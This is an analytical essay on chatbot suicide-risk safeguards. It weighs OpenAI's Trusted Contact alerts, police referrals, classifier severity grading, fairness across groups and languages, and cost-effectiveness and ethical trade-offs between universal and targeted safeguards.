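The alert contains the user's name and a notice that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, but none of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, and ChatGPT meanwhile suggests ways for the user to contact the person directly.

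These rules lower *C* because the user has agreed to the alert in advance, expects it, and has picked someone they trust to receive it. A mistaken alert might lead to an awkward phone call, but it is much less likely to cause lasting damage than one sent to a relative the user would never have chosen. However, the warning gives a user who doesn't want the alert a reason to stop talking.

An hour is fast for a human review but may be too slow in an emergency. The contact may also be asleep or at work when the review ends. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service.

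Trusted Contact's biggest weakness is probably that few people know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account, and the app didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app. ChatGPT hadn't told the reporter, her editor or several other existing users about the feature either. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

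If 2% of users in danger have named a contact and the software detects 60% of them, alerts could help at most 1.2% of the people who need them. Improving detection to 90% would raise this to 1.8%, but doubling the number of people with a contact would raise it to 2.4%. OpenAI could get twice as many people to name a contact by mentioning the feature when they create an account, which would take very little work.

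OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Such a person may not want to name anyone, and the feature doesn't work until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

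People who have been through a crisis seem to want this option. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. They said it would help to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The participants were already in peer support groups, so they may be more willing than most to let another person know.

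### Police and emergency services

OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. It notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same policy a week later.

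OpenAI planned an exception for minors. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user* reports that the company would first try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Later that September, OpenAI was still working out how and when to do this.

A police visit can save the life of someone in immediate danger, but it can also frighten or humiliate people, and the risk of serious harm is greater for some groups. A chatbot operator may also not know where the user is, because an account might have only an email address and the internet connection gives at best a rough location.

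Facebook has more experience with this than any chatbot company. In 2017 it began using software to find posts that suggested a risk of suicide, and its reviewers could ask local emergency services to check on the person. In 2018 it said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. It didn't publish how many were in danger. With the invented values in the table, the visits would have been worthwhile only if more than about 1,170 of those people were in danger.

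Even a full record of the police visits might not show which ones were false alarms. The New York Times reported in 2018 that police had taken one woman to hospital for an assessment although she denied having suicidal thoughts. The visit might have been a false alarm, or she might have hidden her thoughts from the officers.

False alarms are better documented in schools. Many American schools use software such as Gaggle to search pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had reported to a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

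If just over a third of such alerts are right, they barely pass the 33% threshold for a police visit. But the Lawrence figures cover every kind of danger, and a real problem isn't always an emergency. A conversation with a school counsellor would be reasonable for most of these alerts, and schools have staff who know the pupil and can start that conversation the same day. A chatbot operator has no such staff, so it is more tempted to go straight from showing a banner to a drastic response.

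The Associated Press also found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations, about one for every seven alerts. The figure doesn't show how many of those pupils needed hospital care or how the experience affected them, so it can't be used to estimate *B* or *C*.

### Flags that nobody acts on

A system can also flag a person correctly and then do too little. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, as *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* reports. According to their complaint, 181 of those messages had confidence scores above 50% and 23 had scores above 90%, but no safeguard took effect.

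The parents also claim that OpenAI intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards before their son's death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help while its classifier's flags go to nobody. Many things contribute to any suicide, and it's impossible to know what an alert would have changed. But if the complaint is accurate, the problem was the response to the flags rather than detection. A confidence score isn't necessarily a true probability, but hundreds of flags from one teenager are much stronger evidence than any single message, and a system that handled each message separately would not have combined that evidence.

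An operator can't solve this by having a person review every flag. In the earlier example, a classifier as accurate as the one in the Ash audit would flag about 9,900 of every million users. With 800 million weekly users, the number in OpenAI's 2025 estimate, that is 7.9 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 660,000 hours a week, or roughly 16,500 people working full time. With a billion weekly users, it would take about 20,600 people.

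A team with 50 reviewers on duty at all times would need at least 210 staff, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. It could review 600 conversations an hour, or about 100,000 a week. That is 1.3% of the flags, so something else has to filter out the rest first.

The team would also need enough spare capacity to keep to a one-hour limit when cases surge. Suppose it can handle 600 cases an hour and usually receives 500, but the number arriving doubles for three hours after news of a celebrity's death. By the end, 1,200 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait two hours. The team would need another 12 hours to clear the backlog.

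Trusted Contact limits these reviews to people who have signed up, which excludes everyone else regardless of how much danger they are in. A better filter would send reviewers the most serious cases, which requires software that can assess seriousness.

### Grading the risk

A yes-or-no flag can't distinguish someone who sometimes wishes they were dead from someone who is about to act. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether software can make such distinctions. A psychiatrist rated 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts on four levels based on a standard clinical scale. The last column of the table adds a rough chatbot equivalent for each level.

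| Level | What the post contains | Clinical response | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide without personal risk, such as concern for a friend | Make sure resources are available | Banner |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a passive wish to be dead, without a plan | Talk directly, make a safety plan, follow up | Supportive reply and a safety plan |
| Behaviour | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of intent | Prompt evaluation and steps to make the person's surroundings safer | Human review and perhaps an alert |
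| Attempt | A past, recent or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | Emergency care | Urgent human review and perhaps emergency services |

OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to detect harmful content, was good at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones. It was much worse at telling all four apart, and tended to choose the most serious, Attempt. It put 69 of the 123 Behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in that category. An operator that called emergency services for everyone in it would send them to many people who needed a conversation instead.

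General-purpose language models did better with instructions written by a psychiatrist. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the right level for 59% of the posts and was within one level for 89%. It scored 0.56 on a measure that weights the four levels equally, where 1 is perfect, while the moderation tool scored at most 0.40. Every method had the most trouble with Ideation, partly because a passive wish to be dead is hard to distinguish from general distress.

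Rating 1,000 posts with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $1.05. At that price, an operator could grade all 7.9 million flags for about $8,300 a week, far less than it would pay thousands of reviewers. Krishnan and colleagues also warn that indiscriminate flags cause *alarm fatigue*, where reviewers see so many false alarms that they become less careful with real ones. Filtering out the mildest cases would make the remaining reviews more reliable and reduce the cost.

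The comparison somewhat favours the language models. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, rated the posts and wrote the models' instructions, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one person. Two other psychiatrists never differed from the original ratings by more than one level, but they rated only 20 of the posts. The moderation tool wasn't built to grade severity, and Krishnan and colleagues had to choose by hand which of its scores corresponded to each level.

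The posts also differ from chatbot conversations. They are long, all come from a forum about suicide, and over-represent the most serious cases. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering made it less accurate on these posts but more accurate on a second dataset, which consists of short statements written by a clinician. An operator would have to test any grading system on its own users' conversations.

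California's law may push operators in this direction, because it requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Krishnan and colleagues argue that a proportionate response requires grading severity. But the threshold rule requires a probability, which a four-level rating doesn't provide. To set its thresholds, an operator would have to check a sample of cases at each level to see how many were real.

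Operators must also update the rating as a user's risk changes. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a bereavement or a night of drinking can raise a person's risk too quickly for any scheduled reassessment to detect. At about a tenth of a cent per rating, an operator could rate a conversation again after every new message, so someone who first saw only a banner could get a human review a few minutes later.

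## Judging fairness

Two operators could accept the same estimates of risk, accuracy and benefit and still choose different safeguards because they disagree about what is fair. One might choose the option that would prevent the most harm in total. The other might accept *contractualism*, the view that a choice is fair only if the operator could justify it to each person affected. On that view, one user in great danger can have a stronger claim to protection than any of a million users who each face a tiny risk.

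### Adding up harm and comparing claims

In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's population strategy, then complained that police had fined a friend for driving slightly over 80 on the motorway when they could have gone after reckless young drivers instead. John suggests that such reactions may reflect more than a failure to follow the arithmetic. People have a reason to protect those at greatest risk and a separate reason to do the most good overall, and sometimes they can't do both.

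Comparing claims is most attractive when the harms differ greatly in size. Kelleher discusses a choice between preventing one death and curing mild headaches in a huge number of people. If only the total matters, some number of headaches must outweigh the death. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by comparing people in pairs. Nobody's headache is as bad as dying, so on this view preventing the death takes priority however many headaches there are.

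Tiny risks of death are a harder case, because some of the people who face them will die. The philosopher Norman Daniels imagines five tablets and six people. Alice will die unless she gets all five tablets. The other five each have a one in five chance of dying, which one tablet would remove. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels thinks Alice has the stronger claim because so much of the risk is concentrated on her. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that whoever would die among the five will be just as badly off as Alice, only later.

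Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice's claim is stronger but doubts that it should decide the matter. He imagines two automated firing squads, only one of which can be stopped. One will certainly kill a single prisoner, and the other will kill one of 1,000 prisoners at random. He sees no reason to prefer stopping the first. All these philosophers would choose prevention if it saved more lives than rescue.

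A flagged user is like Alice, and the people better default behaviour would save are like the others, because nobody will ever know who they were. By this reasoning, an operator shouldn't favour flagged users merely because it can identify them. But the operator needs some evidence that the universal safeguard would save more people, and for most universal safeguards there is none.

### Justifying a reminder and an alert

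If a break reminder takes five seconds to dismiss and those seconds are entirely lost, about 315 million reminders would use up 50 years, roughly what a young adult loses by dying. On the first view, the reminder would be worthwhile if it prevented one such death for every 315 million times it appeared. Contractualists would accept it even more readily, because no one person's loss of five seconds compares with the loss of a life. Annoyance is therefore a weak objection on either view. The risk of interrupting someone in a crisis is a stronger objection, because people on both sides would then have serious claims.

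An alert can seriously harm the person it exposes. In the earlier example of human review, 100 flags led to about 22 alerts, eight or nine of which were wrong. If a wrong alert causes only an awkward conversation, both views favour sending alerts. But if it reveals to an abusive parent what a child has confided, that child's complaint may be as strong as the claim of someone an alert would help.

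Contractualists disagree about when to assess such complaints. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, while *ex post* contractualists consider what happens to each person. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), John argues that the ex ante version matches most people's intuitions in many cases like Rose's, though perhaps not all. A typical flagged teenager might accept alerts in advance, because an alert is more likely to help than to harm, but one whose parent turns violent could still object to the outcome. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm that people suffer and the risks they have to live with. An operator that followed this proposal would have to justify its policy both to the teenager who was harmed and to those who were not harmed but had to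 worry about it.

Kugelberg (2021) argues in *Values for victims and vectors of disease* that contractualist work on pandemic policy neglects the value people place on choosing for themselves. This argument strongly supports OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose who is alerted, but the support is weaker if few adults know the feature exists.

### Prediction models that work worse for some groups

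Average accuracy can hide large differences in who gets help. Yates Coley and colleagues built two models that predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using records of nearly 14 million visits to seven US health systems. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that the 5% of visits one model rated as highest risk preceded nearly half of the suicides among white patients, but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

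If everyone selected got help that cut their risk by 20%, suicides would fall by about 10% among white patients and 1.4% in the other groups. The 1.4% figure is uncertain because only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients took place in the 90 days before a suicide.

Part of the problem is that patients who have trouble getting care, or whose doctors are less likely to diagnose them, leave fewer signs of risk in their records. Recorded outcomes may also be wrong. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths recorded either as suicides or as injuries of undetermined intent. The odds of an undetermined verdict were 2.4 times as high for Black people as for white people. If some of the undetermined deaths were suicides, some of a model's apparent false alarms may have been correct, and an audit using the same records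 wouldn't reveal this.

Other models have done better. Kaiser Permanente audited the model it uses to predict suicide attempts in Washington State and found no racial or ethnic disparity. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* also reports steady performance across demographic groups in a sample of 77,973 patients. But *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that this sample had no patients recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native, so the result doesn't show how well the model works for them. Small groups can also produce alarming figures. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* found a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests, but one of its outcomes included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity for that group could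 only be 0% or 100%.

Even if a classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone, a larger share of its flags would be wrong in groups with fewer true cases. Suppose it catches 90% of true cases and leaves 99% of other people unflagged. In a group where 1% of people are true cases, 48% of its flags would be right. In a group where 0.2% are, only 15% would be. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when base rates differ, an imperfect test can't equalise both its error rates and the share of its flags that are right. An operator must therefore decide which kind of equality matters more. Missing the same small share of true cases in each group is probably more important for a banner, while the share of flags that are wrong matters much more for a police visit.

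### Language, dialect and identity

Chatbot classifiers work from what people write, so language may matter more for them than medical records do. Many evaluations cover only English, including Rein and colleagues' test of crisis support and the evaluation of the crisis filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025).

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on social media posts in other languages. The table shows results for the four collections about suicidal ideation. The scores combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. For the last column, software translated the posts into English and back.

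| Language | Best model | Ministral 8B, a small open model | Best model, after translation there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The collections differ in size and quality, so the table doesn't show that models are better at Thai than Spanish. The gap between models is more informative, because an operator that scans messages with a small, cheap model could miss many people who write in these languages, even if its best model would have identified them. The best models in the study are now old, and current ones probably do better.

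Translating everything into English first might help. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), translation did not reduce performance on transcripts of calls in Levantine Arabic, but the study used only one sample and one translation model. Raihan and colleagues' test was harsher because it translated each post twice.

A model can also apply different standards in different languages, even when it knows both well. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 the same posts in English and Chinese. In Chinese, the models underestimated the severity of depression more often and missed more remarks that stigmatised mental illness. The difference in catching these remarks was small for GPT-4o, which caught 47% in English and 43% in Chinese, missing more than half in both languages.

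Crisis replies also depend on local knowledge. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) includes indirect expressions of despair common in Mexico and gives credit only for helplines that operate there. Referring someone in Mexico City to 988 is useless because that line doesn't serve Mexico.

There is less evidence on dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model it tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and showed this bias in its decisions. It didn't test how well models detect suicide risk, and no published study seems to have tested this across dialects.

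Results for other groups vary greatly between models. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently eight models judged suicide risk when the gender, ethnicity and age attached to messages changed. Fairness scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, where 1 is best. On a second mental health task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 and its smaller version scored 0.57, so an operator can't assume a more capable model is fairer.

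Chatbots that detect risk equally well across groups may still respond to those groups differently. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, added one sentence about identity, such as "I'm an immigrant", to posts about suicidal thoughts and compared the replies of six models. Each model recognised the risk and offered crisis resources at almost the same rate whichever identity the writer gave, but some models explained the distress differently. When a post described worries about rent, the reply mentioned "financial worries" if the writer was white and "your immigration status" if the writer was an immigrant.

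On one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed distress on a marginalised identity in 8.7% of replies and on a majority identity in 0.3%. It did so in 34% of replies to immigrants, yet fewer than 3% of the six models' replies to immigrants offered a resource meant for them. An unsupported explanation can still be correct, and Goel and colleagues didn't ask users how such replies felt. But a person who mentions their background in passing may reasonably object to being told that it is the problem. Instructions written with a clinician reduced unsupported explanations to less than 1% of replies across the models, though the models then engaged less with identity in general.

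Default behaviour is subject to these inequalities too, because the chatbot has to interpret the same words that a classifier would. A safeguard that runs on a timer avoids them only because it doesn't take into account what the user says.

### Police visits and involuntary care

Mistakes matter most when the response uses force. About one in five people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, had a known mental illness. Police killed Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. Most welfare checks end without violence, and nobody has a full count of them, so these figures don't show the risk of a single visit. But they suggest that the risk is unequal and that a user may have good reason to fear a visit meant to help.

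Hospitalising people against their will can also harm them. A 2025 study by Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy examined emergency evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Which doctor a person saw was largely a matter of chance, and some doctors committed people more readily than others. Among people whom only some doctors would have committed, hospitalisation more than doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime. These results don't apply to people whom every doctor would have committed, and hospitalisation may well have saved some of them. But software that sends more borderline cases for evaluation would add mostly to the group that seems to have been harmed.

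Bias is also most likely to affect the decision in borderline cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 language models prioritised emergency calls. Race, gender and religious appearance affected the models' choices when a call's severity was unclear, but had little effect when it was obvious. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and racial bias was stronger in English, so an audit in one language could miss a problem in the other. An operator that involved the police only in unmistakable emergencies would avoid much of this bias and many false alarms.

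### Privacy and the risk that people stop talking

A targeted safeguard acts on a few users, but the operator has to scan everyone's messages to find them. Most people will never notice, but some will care that a reviewer could read what they wrote at their lowest moment, even if no alert follows. A false flag can also be upsetting. In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues told the model in its instructions that a false flag is "jarring and distressing" for someone who isn't suicidal.

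The larger worry is that people in danger will stop talking. In 1997, Ford and colleagues published an experiment in which 562 American teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. When the promise was unconditional, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% when it had exceptions. The teenagers were responding to an imaginary visit, but their answers suggest that honest warnings about exceptions make some people less willing to come back.

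Fear of being sent to hospital seems to be a common reason people hide suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber reported in 2020 on 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, shows how hard the choice is. According to NPR, she wrote to a therapist persona called Harry for months, and the record runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents learned of the conversations months after her death in February 2025, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

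Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. An alert might have given someone who loved her a chance to help, and there were months in which to send one. But in an essay for The New York Times, Reiley suggested that her daughter may have held back from her therapist because she feared being committed. In that case, she might have held back from ChatGPT too if she had expected it to report her. Nobody can know what she would have done, or whether an alert would have changed what happened.

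An operator would need to know how many users the prospect of alerts would stop from talking, and how much an alert helps compared with a conversation. Suppose 1,000 users would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and 100 of them are in enough danger for an alert. If 5% stop talking, regardless of how much danger they are in, 50 people lose the conversation and 95 get an alert. The policy then does more good than harm only if an alert helps a person just over half as much as a conversation does, or more. If 20% stop talking, 200 lose the conversation and 80 get an alert, so an alert would have to help more than two and a half times as much.

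How much the conversation helps therefore matters as much as how many people are deterred. Holly Wilcox also told NPR that someone who intends to die by suicide needs contact with a trained person who can connect them with care. Losing a conversation that only delays that contact may do little harm, but losing one that keeps the person safe until morning, or persuades them to call a friend, could do a great deal. Operators could start by measuring whether users disclose less after a new alert is announced. Letting users choose a contact in advance should deter fewer people than reporting them to someone they haven't picked.

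### Adults treated as minors

Stricter protection for teenagers requires the operator to know which users are teenagers. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, based on signs such as the age of an account and the times of day it is used. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Adults can remove these by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

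Minors are far more common than users in a crisis, so most of these flags could be right, but the number of mistakes would still be enormous. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of a billion users are under 18, and that the system identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would place 90 million minors and 45 million adults in the teenage settings, and leave 10 million minors outside them.

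For most of the 45 million adults, the harm is a limit on some topics and a request for a photograph. The harm is more serious for an adult in distress who gets a restricted answer and doesn't want to send a company a photo of their face. OpenAI's plan to contact the authorities about minors in imminent danger could also affect an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor.

These burdens may be greater for some groups of adults than for others. When the US standards agency NIST tested software that estimates age from photographs in 2024, error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. OpenAI hasn't published how often its age prediction is wrong for different groups of adults. Even without better predictions, OpenAI could reduce the harm from errors by keeping the strictest limits to topics where they clearly protect teenagers, and by giving every user the same full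 support in a crisis.

### Whether universal safeguards widen inequality

A universal safeguard may be less fair than it sounds, because people may not benefit from it equally. Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin's 2008 paper *The Inequality Paradox* argued that Rose's population strategy can widen health inequalities. People with more money, education and support find it easier to act on advice, and they are often at lower risk to begin with. Frohlich and Potvin wanted additional measures for groups whose social position exposes them to many risks at once.

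Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that this need not happen. They distinguished measures that rely on individuals changing their behaviour from *structural* measures, which change the conditions people live in. A leaflet about a vitamin helps those who read it and can afford to follow it, while adding it to flour reaches everyone who eats bread. Rose had most wanted to change those conditions, so on their account the criticism applies to only some of the measures associated with him.

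Whether inequality widens can also depend on the measure used. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year in a better-off group and 20 in 100,000 in a poorer group of the same size.

| Measure | Deaths in the better-off group | Deaths in the poorer group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Advice that cuts risk by 20% in the better-off group and 10% in the poorer one | 8 | 18 | 10 | 2.25 |
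| A structural change that cuts everyone's risk by 15% | 8.5 | 17 | 8.5 | 2.0 |

The advice increases the ratio between the two groups' death rates but not the difference, and the poorer group is still better off than with nothing. An operator that rejected the advice for the sake of equality would let people in both groups die. The structural change prevents slightly more deaths and narrows the difference, so both moral views would favour it if it cost about the same.

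Among chatbot safeguards, wellbeing tips and break reminders are closest to the leaflet, because they depend on the user's effort. To use a helpline number, the user also needs a private place to talk and a service in their language. Training the model to respond well, or to withhold information about suicide methods, is closer to fortified flour, because the user doesn't have to do anything. It can still widen inequality if the free version of a chatbot runs on a weaker model than the paid one, or if the training works mainly in English. An operator can fix both of these problems, but not a user's income or the local supply of therapists.

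## Comparing whole strategies and testing the choice

Suppose an operator with a million users can afford either a universal safeguard or a targeted one, and wants to prevent as many suicides as possible, whatever their causes. A rough comparison needs only a few numbers, all of them assumed.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides in a year | 100 | A round number, somewhat below the US rate |
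| Effect of the universal safeguard | Cuts everyone's risk by 2% | Invented |
| Effect of the targeted safeguard | Cuts the risk of flagged true cases by 20% | Invented |
| True cases' share of all suicides | 13% or 60% | 0.15% of users, at 100 or 1,000 times the ordinary risk |
| Users flagged | 1,500 true cases and 8,400 false alarms | OpenAI's 0.15% and the accuracy measured on Ash |

The universal safeguard prevents 2 deaths. The targeted one prevents 2.6 if true cases account for 13 of the 100 deaths, and 12 if they account for 60. To prevent more deaths than the universal safeguard, the targeted one would have to cut risk by more than 15% if true cases account for 13 deaths, but by only a little over 3% if they account for 60.

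The 60% figure is probably too high, because it implies that true cases die at eight times the rate of recently discharged psychiatric patients. If they died at the same rate as those patients, true cases would account for 7.5 deaths and the targeted safeguard would prevent 1.5, fewer than the universal one would.

The 2% may also be too high. If only 10 of the 100 people who die would have mentioned their distress to the chatbot, better default behaviour would have to cut those 10 people's risk of dying by 20% to prevent two deaths.

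### What changes the order

The table shows how many deaths each strategy prevents when one assumption changes.

| Strategy | True cases account for 13% of deaths | True cases account for 60% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Universal alone | 2 | 2 |
| Targeted alone | 2.6 | 12 |
| Targeted, but flags miss half of the true cases | 1.3 | 6 |
| Targeted, but it raises risk by 5% | 0.65 extra deaths | 3 extra deaths |
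| Both, working independently | 4.5 | 13.8 |
| Both, helping only the same people | 2.6 | 12 |

Missed cases reverse the ranking of the strategies only when risk is spread widely. If the targeted safeguard harms people, the ranking reverses in both columns. The damage is greatest where targeting had looked best, because there the safeguard reaches more of the people who are close to dying. An operator can't dismiss the possibility of harm, because the online skills training that Simon and colleagues tested appeared to increase self-harm.

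Running both safeguards is usually best, but the benefit depends on how much they overlap. A better default reply and a phone call from a counsellor might help in different ways, so their combined benefit would be close to the sum of the two. A helpline number in the reply and the same number in a banner could easily help only the same people. The safeguards can also interfere with each other. If the prospect of an alert stopped a fifth of users from talking about suicide, default behaviour that relies on them doing so would prevent 1.6 deaths instead of 2.

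The universal safeguard affects 500,000 people for each death it prevents. The targeted one affects about 3,800 in the first column, including false alarms, and 825 in the second, but these figures count only one week's flags. If false alarms occurred at random every week, about 355,000 of the million users would get at least one within a year, and the 3,800 would rise to roughly 137,000. The true figure is probably much lower, because the same people tend to set off a classifier repeatedly.

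A safeguard can affect many people without imposing a large burden, since half a million people can use a better-trained model without noticing any difference.

### What economists have found

Economists also ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, simulated a US health system that uses a prediction model to choose patients for help. Each flagged patient gets a short $76 assessment and then one of two kinds of help. They counted a programme as worth its cost if it spends no more than $150,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health) it gains.

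| Help for flagged patients | Yearly cost per patient | Assumed fall in suicide attempts | Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | Share of flagged patients who would otherwise attempt suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 17% | 0.8% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 36% | 1.7% |

These requirements are low because each death takes away so many years of life. Ross and colleagues compare them with US stroke guidelines, which recommend offering blood thinners to some heart patients whose yearly risk is between 0.6% and 2%. Three existing suicide prediction models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at the same specificity. All three were accurate enough for the calls, but only one for the therapy.

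At a sensitivity of 25%, the assessments and calls would prevent about five deaths and 59 attempts a year per million patients. About 50,000 people would be flagged, so the cost would be around $8.6 million before any savings on hospital care.

The results depend heavily on how well the help works. If the calls were half as effective, the model would need a sensitivity of 34%. The evidence for the calls came mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, and Ross and colleagues knew of no evidence from outpatients whom a health system had identified and contacted. They recommended pilot studies and considered it too early to introduce any particular model on a large scale. A year later, Simon and colleagues published their trial in outpatients and found no benefit from either programme.

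The simulation also assumes that risk is highly concentrated, with the 1% of patients at highest true risk accounting for about two-thirds of suicide attempts. This favours targeting, provided a model can find those patients.

A wider survey of the evidence gives a favourable but uneven picture. Le, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluations of preventive interventions for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 69 studies, and 67% of them found better outcomes at an acceptable cost or a saving. Universal, targeted and combined programmes all had successes:

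- Training the public to recognise suicide risk was worth its cost in Australia and the United States, but the result in the United Kingdom was uncertain.
- Means restriction gave mixed results, because physical barriers were worth their cost at some sites and not at others.
- Screening for suicide risk was worth its cost in all three studies of adults who had already harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts.
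- Psychotherapy for people who had harmed themselves did well in most studies, but not for British adolescents.
- Programmes that combined several levels of prevention mostly did well over ten years or more.

The review by Le and colleagues doesn't show whether universal or targeted safeguards are better, because 64 of its 69 studies compared a programme with usual care or with nothing. One exception, an economic analysis of the SEYLE school programmes, found their value uncertain after 12 months. Nearly all the studies come from high-income countries, and programmes looked better in the United States partly because health care costs more there, so preventing an emergency saves more. None of the programmes in the review is a chatbot safeguard.

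The conclusion can also depend on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. Le and colleagues use a limit of $50,000 instead of $150,000 and report that therapy for the patients in Ross and colleagues' simulation would be worth its cost only if the model had a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 97%. None of the three existing models comes close to this.

The same reasoning gives a spending limit for a chatbot safeguard. Assuming each death prevented saves 15 years in full health, the universal safeguard in the worked comparison saves 30 such years per million users. If each of those years is valued at $150,000, the safeguard is worth up to $4.50 per user; at $50,000, it is worth up to $1.50. Retraining a model almost certainly costs far less than that per user, so the main uncertainty is whether the 2% effect is real.

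### Randomising a safeguard

An operator can test which strategy works better by randomly assigning users to different safeguards. Medicine has little evidence of this kind. *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* notes that in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening the general population for suicide risk. Seyedsalehi and Fazel call for testing prediction models in trials that randomise whole groups, such as clinics. A chatbot operator can usually randomise individuals, which is more efficient, but it should assign a parent and child to the same group when it tests alerts to parents.

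The wording of a safeguard is the easiest thing to test. Half of flagged users could see the current banner, and the other half could see one with a question about what is stopping them from calling. The Koko trial of a message about barriers to using crisis services used this design.

Testing a *threshold* is almost as simple. Suppose human reviewers now see every conversation with an estimated risk above 20%, and the operator is considering lowering the threshold to 10%. The operator could send a random half of the conversations between 10% and 20% to reviewers and continue to review everything above 20%. Nobody would lose protection, and the trial would include only the people the decision affects.

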